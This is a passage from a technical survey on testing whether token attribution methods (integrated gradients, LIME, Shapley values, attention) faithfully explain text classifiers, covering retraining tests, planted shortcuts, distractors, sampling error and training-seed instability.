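The two kinds of model were trained differently, so the test isn't the only thing that changed. Still, the attribution method was essentially the same, so it is unlikely to explain a jump from −27.9 to 100.9. As the 2023 paper points out, scores around 90% for diabetes suggest that only a few words are critical there. In the steady-decline example above, a ranking would score 90% by removing all the useful evidence in the first round. The IMDB result barely changed, as you would expect if reviews express an opinion in many places.

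The signed scores can exceed 100% because the formula uses fully masked performance as its minimum. Removing only the supporting tokens leaves the contrary evidence, so the model predicts the wrong class more often than it would by guessing. On IMDB, using the sign more than doubled the score, so some of the apparent noise in an absolute ranking may come from mixing evidence for and against the decision.

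### How concentrated the scores were

Madsen and colleagues also plotted cumulative attribution curves, which show the attribution share of the top-k tokens as k grows, to decide whether to mask a fixed number of tokens or a percentage. Masking one token at a time would have made sense if ten tokens had held nearly all the attribution, say 99%. The scores were not concentrated enough to make that the general procedure, although attention on the bAbI questions came close. In the main text they call attention sparser than the other scores, but in the appendix they limit this to some datasets, bAbI in particular. On the other datasets, integrated gradients were usually the most concentrated, and the differences were probably too small to matter to a reader.

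Like any attribution share, these curves describe the attribution scores, not how many tokens the decision needs. On the diabetes records, RoBERTa scored 31 points higher with the full text than with fully masked text, and masking ten well-chosen tokens removed 21 of those points.

### Evidence outside the scored text

On SNLI, the experiment scored and masked only the premise, because the LSTM's attention covered only that sentence. The hypothesis stayed visible and was a very good predictor on its own. With the premise fully masked, RoBERTa still reached 71%, compared with 91% for the full input and 34% for always choosing the most common class.

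So 37 of the 57 points that RoBERTa gained over the simple guess were available without any scored tokens. The 71% comes from a retrained model, which may rely on the hypothesis more than the original did, but the original very likely relied on it partly too. The RACU of 56.7 doesn't reflect this, because it covers only the fall from 91% to 71%. A list of the top premise words could be accurate and still omit the main reason for the label, so it is better to score both texts when a classifier takes two.

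### What retraining can distort

Retraining means the test measures a different classifier from the one that made the original decision. The results therefore describe an architecture trained on a certain dataset, and can't establish whether an explanation of one deployed model is faithful. The test also takes a lot of compute, since every step needs new training runs and new scores for the entire dataset. Madsen and colleagues consider it impractical for exact Shapley values and difficult for large language models.

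Masking can also leak the label. The tests compute attributions for the correct class, so which tokens get masked depends on the label. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with the word "and", which might be slightly more common in positive reviews. Suppose it appears in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. A classifier using only this word gets 60% right. If the method ranks "and" highly only for positive reviews, masking removes it from those and leaves it in the negative ones. Any review that still contains "and" must then be negative. A classifier that labels those 40 reviews negative and the rest positive gets 140 of 200 right, so masking has raised accuracy from 60% to 70%.

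On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly at 60% masking, which should be impossible if masking only removes information. The positions of the masks can carry information too. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows on images that the shape of the masked area alone can reveal the class and strongly change the result. Recursive ROAR can partly correct the leak, because a faithful method should next rank "and" highly for the negative reviews. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

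A different flaw can make a ranking look better than it is. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps for images before running ROAR. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about what the network computes, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A second kind of smoothing improved it in 74. With a blurred map, ROAR removes whole patches, which lowers the retrained network's accuracy more than removing scattered pixels does. When half of each bird photograph was removed at random, retrained networks were 71% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed one rectangle.

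Song and colleagues did not test text, where they expect the bias may look different, but their theoretical argument still applies. The retrained classifier measures how much information about the label is left in the data, whichever features the original model used. A ranking that always put words from a sentiment dictionary first could therefore do very well on film reviews without using the original classifier. ROAR results are more convincing alongside a test on the original model.

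### Removal by percentile in newer models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, removed tokens by percentile in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without retraining. Their score corrects a weakness of attention weights: a token with a large weight still contributes little if its vector is short or points away from the weighted sum. If $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight of token *j*, $v_j$ its vector and $o$ the layer's output, the contribution weight is

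$$c_j = \alpha_j\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,\cos(o, v_j).$$

The correction matters most for the first token, which often receives spare attention in language models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it received 71% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14% of the contribution. Including it makes attention look far more concentrated than it is. The average entropy of the attention weights was 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it, equivalent to weights spread evenly over about 3 and 14 tokens. Without the first token, the contribution weights had an entropy of 2.27, equivalent to about 10 tokens.

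The removal experiments set the vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how well the models predicted mathematics problems and web text. Ranking tokens by contribution weights worked better than ranking them by attention at every removal rate, whether the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens were removed. When the lowest-ranked tokens were removed first, Llama also kept its original accuracy on question-answering tasks such as BoolQ up to higher removal rates with contribution weights than with attention. The lower part of the ranking therefore identified many tokens that the model could do without.

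The paper reports no drop-off at 10% to 20% like the one found in 2021, but this doesn't refute the earlier finding. It compares the scores with each other, not with a random ranking, so it can't show at what point a ranking is no longer better than chance. It also ranks tokens separately within each layer, and most of the tests involve predicting text rather than classifying it.

The experiments show how a false drop-off could arise. Cunningham and Muça Cirone normally protected the first token, and others that behave like it, from removal. When they lifted this protection, removing the tokens ranked highest by attention made the models collapse immediately. The tokens responsible carry almost no meaning, but on a graph the collapse would look like proof that attention ranks the most important words first.

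## Testing explanations against features known to matter

In removal and retraining tests, researchers have to infer which tokens matter from changes in the output, because nobody knows the correct ranking in advance. They can instead plant a feature in the training data, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and check whether the attributions identify it.

### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but probably won't hold elsewhere. For example, classifiers trained on film reviews can learn to ignore most of the text when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created artificial shortcuts to test attribution methods. The simplest version works like this:

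1. Invent two tokens that appear nowhere in the data, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Copy some training texts, insert one of the two tokens at a random position in each copy, and set the label to match the token, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Insert the tokens into test texts in the same way and run both classifiers. The first should get almost every label right, and the second should do no better than chance.
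5. Compute attributions for the first classifier on these texts and check whether the planted token ranks at the top.

The fourth step confirms that the planted token matters. The classifiers trained with shortcuts averaged over 99.9% accuracy on the altered texts, while those trained without them got 50%. Since the labels depended only on the inserted tokens, a classifier could not score that high without using them.

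Bastings and colleagues also planted two shortcuts that need a pair of tokens. In the "token in context" version, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is present. In the "ordered pair" version, the label depends on which of "#0" and "#1" comes first, and both are present. Real shortcuts can also depend on more than one token, such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means little by itself.

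### Precision and rank

Bastings and colleagues used two measures, both averaged over the test texts. The first, precision at *k*, is the share of the top *k* tokens that are planted, where *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The second is how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the planted tokens.

Here are three possible rankings for a review with an ordered pair, so *k* is 2:

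| Ranking | Precision at 2 | Rank needed |
|---|---|---|
| "#1", "#0", "dull", … | 1 | 2 |
| "#1", "dull", "#0", … | 0.5 | 3 |
| "#1", "dull", …, with "#0" in 40th place | 0.5 | 40 |

Someone who saw only the top two tokens of the second or third ranking would probably conclude that "#1" determines the label. That would be wrong, because "#1" appears in texts of both classes. A list with a precision of 0.5 can therefore contain a token that matters and still not show the rule.

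### What the test found for LSTM and BERT

The experiments covered short film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows precision on the full film reviews. A token's gradient has one number for each number in its embedding, so a method has to combine them into a single score for the token. "Gradient length" squares the gradient's numbers, adds them and takes the square root of the sum. "Gradient times input" multiplies each gradient number by the matching embedding number and adds the results.

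| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
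| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Every method found the single token almost perfectly in the LSTM, but none did nearly as well on both of the two-token shortcuts. A test with only one planted token would therefore have made them all look reliable. Gradient length was the best choice for BERT but found only about half of the paired tokens in the LSTM. On toxic comments, its list for the LSTM had to include an average of 26 tokens to cover the "in context" pair, so a list of five could easily miss part of the rule.

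Details that explanations rarely mention also made a large difference. For BERT on toxic comments, ranking tokens by gradient length put the single planted token first on average. Averaging the same gradient values, which lets positive and negative values cancel out, put it between 43rd and 48th. LIME's precision on BERT's ordered pairs in film reviews rose from 0.44 with 100 altered copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but hardly improved further with 3,000. These results come from one training run per classifier, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

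### Rarer shortcuts and real names

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) point out in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* that these shortcuts are extreme cases. They instead planted actors' names in film reviews, one name for each class, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews cut accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative ones cut it from 70% to 33%. Even when each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label 80% of the time, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points.

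To test attributions, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and made two versions of each, one with the "negative" actor and one with a random name. A good method should give the planted name a larger absolute score than the random one. LIME did better than integrated gradients. The team's own method, Head-based Token Attribution, finds the attention heads that push the output towards a label and traces their effect back to tokens. It separated the planted names from the random ones more clearly than LIME did, using one run of the model per review instead of 3,000.

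More realistic shortcuts make it less certain that the planted feature mattered. More than half of the positive reviews kept their correct label despite the "negative" actor, so the name may have mattered little in some of them, and a low score for it would then be correct. The comparison also doesn't show whether the name ranked near the top. A method could perfectly separate planted names from random ones and still leave the planted names out of a five-word list.

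### Distractors that should not matter

The reverse test adds text that should be irrelevant and checks whether a method highlights it. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) introduced the LongRA dataset for this test. One prompt mentions a flight landing in Japan, then a dream about a grandmother, and ends with "I was staying in the capital,". The next word should be "Tokyo", and the dream is the distractor. The dataset includes only prompts for which GPT-2 predicted the same word with and without the distractor.

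For each attribution method, they added words in ranked order until GPT-2 predicted the original word. They compared the resulting sets with those from a greedy search, which starts with no words and keeps adding whichever one most raises the original word's probability.

| Method | Average number of tokens | Sets with no distractor tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 43% |
| Attention, average of all layers | 14.5 | 2% |
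| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 13% |
| Gradient length | 22.5 | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% |
| Attention rollout (attention traced through all layers) | 36.9 | 12% |

Almost every set contained the key word, such as "Japan", so finding it didn't distinguish the methods. The distractor results partly reflect set length, since a set of 37 tokens is much more likely to include an irrelevant one than a set of seven. When *ReAGent* (2024) repeated the test using the greedy search's set length for every method, attention rollout avoided the distractor more often than the greedy search did.

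If the model makes the same prediction without the distractor, the distractor wasn't necessary, but the model may still have used it. The greedy search included distractor tokens in 57% of its sets, although where Vafa and colleagues could check, its sets were only about 20% larger than the smallest possible ones. Some distractor words may help the model once most of the sentence is missing.

Vafa and colleagues also tested a translation model. They translated German sentences separately, joined them in pairs, and counted how often the explanation for one translation included words from the other sentence or its translation. Explanations from integrated gradients included an average of 2.08 irrelevant source words, compared with 0.40 for gradient length and 0.12 for the greedy search.

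### Distractors in larger models

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used LongRA with six language models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On the prompts about countries and capitals, their method Noiser gave the highest scores to the country and the word "capital", and almost ignored the distractor. This test doesn't need a second model to judge the selected words, unlike their test of the minimum share of tokens, but it covers only one sentence template with different countries.

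*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more varied test with 2,000 examples. Each example joins a story excerpt to a science passage and asks a question that only the science passage answers. Two other language models marked the relevant words. The score is the attribution on those words minus the attribution on the whole story excerpt, after scaling all attributions to sum to 1. Integrated gradients and attention rollout scored below zero on all four models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

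A score can be negative even when a method gives the science passage more attribution than the story. If the marked words get 30% of the attribution, the rest of the science passage 35% and the story 35%, the score is −0.05, although the science passage gets 65% in total.

The positive results also conflict with this definition, which caps the score at 1. The paper reports 5.10 for its own method on the Llama model and 3.78 for the runner-up. Either the scaling or the formula must differ from the description, so these results are weak evidence about any of the methods.

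### Joining texts from different classes

One test joins texts from different classes and checks whether the attributions fall on text from the predicted class. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled sentences from many documents, joined them ten at a time and classified each resulting text. An explanation method scored a hit if its top-ranked word came from a document of the predicted class.

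Testing explanations against features known to matter avoids relying on people to mark the evidence. In the newsgroup posts that Poerner and colleagues used, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname "Kolstad" were in the electronics group. One attribution method highlighted the name in an electronics post, probably correctly, but the human annotator had not marked it.

A LIME variant that samples short runs of consecutive words scored hits in 83% to 89% of the newsgroup texts, depending on the network, compared with about 20% for random words. Gradient length did poorly; on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, it scored 61% with one network, below the 69% for random words.

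*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to the full list of scores. It used "mosaics" of two or four texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, half of them from the class to explain. Positive attributions should fall on texts from that class and negative ones on the others. The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that falls on the right texts, after dividing by each text's length so that long texts don't dominate.

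For example, a mosaic might contain one positive and one negative review, with the method explaining the positive class. Suppose the length-adjusted positive and negative scores add up to +0.30 and −0.05 in the positive review, and to +0.10 and −0.25 in the negative one. Positive scores in the positive review and negative scores in the negative review are correctly placed. They make up 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 out of a total of 0.70, so the mosaic's score is 0.79. The calculation needs the absolute values of the negative scores, which the paper's printed formula omits.

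Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Four other gradient-based methods | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Integrated gradients scored only 0.51 on a network with random weights, so the high scores depend on what the classifier learned. But TextFocus measures only which text the attribution falls on. A method that put all its positive attribution on "the" in the positive review could get a perfect score. Real reviews also mix praise and criticism, so some attributions that count as errors may be correct.

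Gradient length worked very well for BERT's planted shortcuts but poorly on Poerner and colleagues' joined texts, probably partly because it has no sign and so doesn't show which class a word supports. A planted shortcut is usually the only strong evidence in the text, so it stands out anyway, but a joined text contains strong evidence for several classes.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary texts?

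Madsen and colleagues considered planting shortcuts the most valid of the earlier approaches they reviewed, but objected that a model may behave very differently on texts that contain a shortcut. So a good result shows only that the explanation method can find known shortcuts of that kind.

The shortcuts did little damage to normal classification, since Bastings and colleagues' classifiers lost no more than 0.6 points of accuracy on ordinary test texts. But this doesn't show that attributions are equally reliable when there is no shortcut, which was the objection. A planted shortcut puts nearly all the evidence in one or two tokens, while an ordinary review may spread it over a dozen. Finding the shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the fifth or tenth token in an ordinary ranking is in the right place.

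The retraining results give some support to the objection. On ordinary film reviews, integrated gradients with a zero baseline beat gradient length for RoBERTa. On film reviews with a single planted token, gradient length beat the same version of integrated gradients for BERT, with a precision of 0.99 compared with 0.59. The models and tests differ, so the planted token may not be the only reason the ranking changed, but the best method on planted features need not be the best on ordinary text.

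The kind of feature matters too. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients highlighted a planted trigger word. When the trigger was the length of the text, the scores rose around and after the length limit, but no single token stood out.

Someone who suspects a particular shortcut should therefore plant one of the same kind. An auditor worried about names could plant names at several frequencies, and one worried about ratings could plant pairs of tokens. Planting a shortcut requires training a copy of the classifier. If the classifier can't be retrained, the auditor can still use joined texts, but these can show only whether the attributions fall on the right passage.

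## Telling weak attributions from noise

Planted tokens show whether a method can find strong evidence. An ordinary list of ten or twenty tokens also contains weak scores, which may have causes other than weak evidence. The method may have taken too few random samples. The score may depend on chance differences in training, so that an equally good classifier would rely on a different token. Or the method may give high scores to certain words and positions whatever the classifier has learned. Any of these could contribute to the noisy lower ranks in the retraining experiments. More computation reduces only the sampling error, so it makes sense to deal with that first.

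### Sampling error

LIME scores and sampled Shapley values can change from run to run because both rely on random sets of tokens, while leave-one-out and integrated gradients return the same scores every time for a given classifier and text. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples per run. The top five features varied, and even the top three came in different orders. The paper attributes this partly to the step that limits the explanation to a few features, which makes irrelevant ones more likely to be included.

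Burger, Chen and Le (2023) found the same problem with text (*Are Your Explanations Reliable?*). They explained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers using between 1,000 and 7,000 samples, and compared the results with explanations from 5,000 samples. Although the classifiers and texts stayed the same, the average similarity was 84% and 82% on two datasets and only 71.5% on IMDB film reviews. With fewer than 4,000 samples, even slightly changing the number of samples gave very different explanations of the film reviews.

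The error in a sampled Shapley value is easy to estimate from the spread of its samples. Each sample is the change in the classifier's output when the token is added to a random set of the others. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each token gets 200 independent samples. The standard error of the difference between two tokens' scores is then 0.04. Two tokens with true scores of 0.05 and 0.04 will be ranked in the wrong order in about 40% of runs, while tokens with true scores of 0.30 and 0.05 will practically never swap.

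Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the number of samples each token needs. If the scores are $a_i$ and $a_j$ and the standard deviations per sample are $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, it is

$$n = \left(\frac{z}{a_i-a_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2),$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 5% level. For 0.30 and 0.05, this gives (1.96 / 0.25)² × 0.32 = 19.7, or 20 samples. For 0.05 and 0.04, it gives (1.96 / 0.01)² × 0.32, or about 12,300. Each sample takes two runs of the classifier, with and without the token, so settling the order of these two weak tokens takes about 49,000 runs.

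Goldwasser and Hooker treat these numbers as lower bounds and suggest adding a buffer of, for example, 10%, but a larger buffer would be better. With exactly *n* samples, the test succeeds only about half the time, because the estimated gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. An 80% chance of success requires about twice as many samples, or 40 for the first pair and 25,100 for the second.

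A method needs far fewer samples to show that two weak tokens each have some effect than to rank them. With the same standard deviation, it takes about 250 samples to distinguish a true score of 0.05 from zero.

### Certifying the top tokens

Goldwasser and Hooker also provide tests for a finished ranking. One test certifies the order, starting by comparing the top feature with every feature below it. The top rank is verified only if all these comparisons are significant. The test then repeats this for the second feature and continues down the list until a comparison is not significant. Another test certifies a set of K features by comparing each feature inside the set with each one outside, ignoring the order within the set.

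Both tests correct for the analyst picking the winner after seeing the scores. A feature can rank first by luck, so an ordinary test would overstate the evidence for it. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the correction is equivalent to raising the threshold from 1.645 to 1.96. The tests assume that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed. Kernel SHAP's estimates are not independent, because it uses the same samples for every feature, but this did no visible harm in the experiments.

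In those experiments, Goldwasser and Hooker explained neural networks trained on five tables of data, such as census and credit records, with 12 to 30 features each. For 30 inputs from each table, they ran each Shapley method 50 times with the default number of samples, a little over 2,000. At the 5% level, the error rate did not exceed 4% for any input.

The tests were reliable, but they often verified very little. For more than a quarter of the German credit inputs, they couldn't verify even the top feature at the 5% level. The median number of verified ranks was one, and the maximum was six. It was easier to verify which features ranked highest than to verify their order. One algorithm, which could draw up to 50,000 samples, verified the set of the top five features on all five tables, but their order on only one, and only at the looser 20% level. A review has many more tokens than a credit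 application has fields, and many of those tokens have similar scores, so its verified list would probably be short too.

These tests need no separate correction for the number of features, because a rank passes only if all its comparisons succeed, but testing every token in a text separately does require one. If none of the 179 tokens in a review had an effect, about nine would still pass a test against zero at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the number of samples needed for a score of 0.05 from 250 to about 840. Comparing every pair of tokens takes 15,931 tests, which raises the 20 samples from the example to about 110 and the 12,300 to about 69,500.

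Sampling until a gap becomes significant also makes a false result more likely, because each repeated test is another chance for one to occur. Goldwasser and Hooker's StableSHAP algorithm avoids this by discarding the samples for two features whenever their comparison fails, then drawing a larger new batch for those two alone.

Language models that classify by writing an answer may answer the same prompt differently each time, which adds another source of noise. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, collect several answers to the original prompt and several to a copy with one token swapped for a similar one. They check whether answers to the two prompts differ more than answers to the same prompt do. Each token gets a p-value, averaged over several swaps. An average of p-values isn't generally a valid p-value, so borderline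 tokens need caution. Doubling the average makes it valid. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals.

### Equally good classifiers with different explanations

Retraining a classifier can change even exact scores. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers. The lower layers came from BERT, RoBERTa or smaller versions of them. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to 88% to 98% of test texts, depending on the dataset and model.

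When two classifiers gave a text the same label, their top 25% of tokens were compared by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. For example, both classifiers labeled one sentence from a film review "positive". One ranked "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" highest. The other ranked "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and two pieces of the word "deftly" highest. The lists share two of ten different tokens, so the overlap is 20%.

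Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained classifier with an "untrained" one whose final layers had new random weights. One would expect much less overlap here. The table shows averages over four datasets and four models.

| Method | Overlap with another trained classifier | Overlap with the "untrained" classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
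| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random lists would overlap by about 14%. An overlap of 56% means the lists share roughly 72% of their tokens, so more than a quarter of the top tokens from integrated gradients changed when the starting weights did. Only Kernel SHAP clearly distinguished trained classifiers from untrained ones. When tokens were ranked by gradient length, a place in the top quarter was hardly evidence that the final layers had learned anything about that token.

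However, the untrained classifiers still had some information about sentiment, because their lower layers kept their learned weights. On single sentences from film reviews, the untrained version of BERT was right 21% of the time and that of DistilRoBERTa 80%. A classifier with no information about sentiment would score about 50%. BERT's score also shows that it separated the classes well, since swapping its labels would make it right 79% of the time. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect real evidence, and a stricter test would also remove what the lower layers had learned about the task.

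Attributions for untrained classifiers beat random scores at finding tokens whose removal flips the decision. Zafar and colleagues count this as another failure, but that seems too harsh. A network with random weights still computes its output from the tokens, so a faithful method should find the ones that affect it.

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues trained 200 copies of a French classifier that separates news from opinion articles. Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network and divides it among the tokens at each layer. It involves no sampling, so all the variation came from training. For two short news texts, the scores from different copies had correlations of only 0.15 and 0.39. Restricting the comparison to copies with statistically indistinguishable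 accuracy made little difference. In another article, two copies emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while a third emphasised nouns such as "parties" and "government". Every token got a non-zero score from at least some copies in a set of 100.

The instability depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained classifiers to separate ten-word sentences that contained "John" from the same sentences with "James". The scores were almost identical across 100 models and concentrated on the name. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the correlation between one model's scores and the average of the others fell to about 0.7. (Correlations with an average run higher than those between individual models; this one corresponds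 to roughly 0.5 for a pair.)

The highest scores in that class tended to fall at the beginning and end of the sentence and near the replaced word. The classifiers may have responded to the random word being out of place, but the first and last words had nothing to do with the class. Fairly stable scores can therefore reflect a shared bias toward certain positions, so stability alone doesn't show that a token explains the decision.

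### Is disagreement between models noise?

Whether it matters that a retrained copy of a classifier gives a different list depends on what the explanation is for. If a defendant wants to know why one particular classifier made a decision, the copy's list doesn't show that the original explanation is wrong. Two classifiers can reach the same label from different words, and both explanations can be right. Zafar and colleagues appeal to the principle that equivalent models should have equal attributions, but models are equivalent only if they give the same output for every possible input. Agreement on 88% to 98% of test texts falls well short of this, and the two models may disagree more on the altered texts that attribution methods also use.

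Instability is a serious objection to the claim that certain words make an article an opinion piece. It is also a serious objection when a company retrains its classifier every month and keeps publishing the old explanation.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. When two features carry the same information, no ranking can reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put one feature above the other. If the two features are interchangeable, their order reverses in half of all retrainings. The theorem covers a feature's importance over a whole dataset, but words that usually appear together pose the same problem in text. If reviewers who write "superb" usually also write "loved", the training data does little to determine which word a classifier relies on more.

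Their remedy is to average the scores over several trained models and report a tie where the models disagree. If the average gap between two features is $\Delta$ and the gap has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across models, the number of models needed is

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The constant is 1.645 squared. If the gaps are normally distributed, the average then has a 5% chance of putting the pair in the wrong order. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.05 needs 11 models and a gap of 0.01 needs 271. The averaged scores describe what this kind of training tends to produce, so they can't replace an explanation of the one classifier that made the decision.

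### Keeping only the stable words

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, used repeated training to find the words that characterise a whole class. They worked with 38,760 web texts in eight classes, such as how-to pages, song lyrics and opinion, and repeated three steps 100 times:

1. Shuffle the texts, train a classifier on two thirds of them and classify the rest.
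2. Compute integrated gradients for the correctly classified texts and select the 20 highest-scoring words in each.
3. Average each word's scores for each class.

They then kept only the words that had made the selection in more than 70% of the rounds.

The unfiltered lists were mostly noise. For informational descriptions, the ten words with the highest average scores included "lollies", "verdant", "forebears" and "gerald". They scored between 0.79 and 0.93, but nine of the ten were selected in only one round, and the tenth in three. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th, scored 0.56 and was selected 98 times. To collect 100 stable words for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average. So a high average score was a very poor guide to whether a word would matter after retraining.

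The filter also works against rare words. A word that appears in only one text can be selected only when that text is among the third held back from training, so it can never reach 70%, even if every classifier relies on it. Rarity doesn't fully explain why "lollies" was selected in only one of the 100 rounds, though, because even a word from a single text would have been available in about 33.

The words that passed the filter made sense, such as "recipe" and "ingredients" for how-to pages and "question" and "answer" for discussion pages. No word passed for transcripts of speech, which is reasonable because the classifiers recognised that class poorly. Rönnqvist and colleagues suggest using the same filter on the attributions for a single text, but they didn't test this.

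### Words and positions that a method prefers

To isolate the preferences of the attribution methods, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with randomly assigned labels. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third used a different punctuation mark in each position. The classifiers were BERT and the newer ModernBERT, each trained with ten seeds. As expected with random labels, they did no better than chance.

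If no position is preferred, the top-ranked token should fall equally often on each of the 20 positions. The table shows how far the results were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1.

| Method | BERT, words and full stops | BERT, full stops and commas | BERT, different marks | ModernBERT, words and full stops | ModernBERT, full stops and commas | ModernBERT, different marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
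| Plain gradients | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Average of all six methods tested | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Plain gradients had the strongest position preference in every column except the last. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, they heavily favoured the first token, while integrated gradients were more balanced between positions but favoured full stops over commas. ModernBERT's average position preference was never stronger than BERT's, but its preference for particular tokens was stronger on all three datasets.

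Some of these patterns may come from the classifiers rather than the methods. If the output of a classifier trained on random labels happens to depend slightly on the first token, an attribution to that token is correct. But the methods gave different results for the same classifiers, so at least some of the patterns must come from the methods. The patterns also varied between seeds by more than chance would explain, so one such classifier isn't enough to measure them.

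Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal the problem. Both were close to zero for every method, including plain gradients, because no token had much effect on the output.

Kamp and colleagues then tested real sentences, some of them causal. They joined three sentences of the same kind in every possible order. The classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.98, but BERT's top tokens still fell slightly too often in the last sentence, especially in texts with no causal statement. In those texts the methods also highlighted more punctuation and function words. This fits Loncour and colleagues' result for sentences without "John", since the top tokens reflect the method's biases when a class has no words of its own.

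The study measured only the top token. Kamp and colleagues expect the preferences to be stronger among lower-ranked tokens, where there is less real evidence to outweigh them, but nobody has confirmed this.

### Comparing scores with classifiers that had nothing to learn

The same idea can provide a yardstick for real texts. Shuffling the labels of the real training data removes the connection between words and classes while keeping the vocabulary and the usual length of the texts. Attributions for classifiers trained on these labels then show which scores a token gets when there is no reason for it. This goes beyond what Kamp and colleagues tested, but it follows from their design:

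1. Train at least 19 classifiers on shuffled labels, each with a new shuffle and seed but otherwise with the same design and settings as the real one. Check that they do no better than chance on new texts.
2. Compute attributions for the text in question with the real classifier and with each of the 19, using the same method and number of samples.
3. Divide each score by the sum of the absolute scores for that text and classifier.
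4. Compare the absolute share of each token with the shares it got from the 19. If there were nothing to find, the real share would be the largest of the 20 only one time in 20.
5. If the claim is about the task and not about one classifier, retrain the real classifier with several seeds and keep only the tokens that pass in most of them.

The third step is needed because a classifier with nothing to learn may give almost the same probability to every text. Its raw scores would then be tiny, and nearly any token from the real classifier would look important beside them. But dividing by the total also lets one very strong token shrink the shares of all the others. The solution is to set aside the tokens that pass, recalculate the remaining shares for all 20 classifiers and test again.

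Testing 179 tokens this way would still pass about nine by chance. A stricter version finds the largest share that each of the 19 classifiers gave to any token, and passes a token only if its share is larger than all 19 of those maximums. The probability that at least one token in the text passes by chance is then about 5% in the first round.

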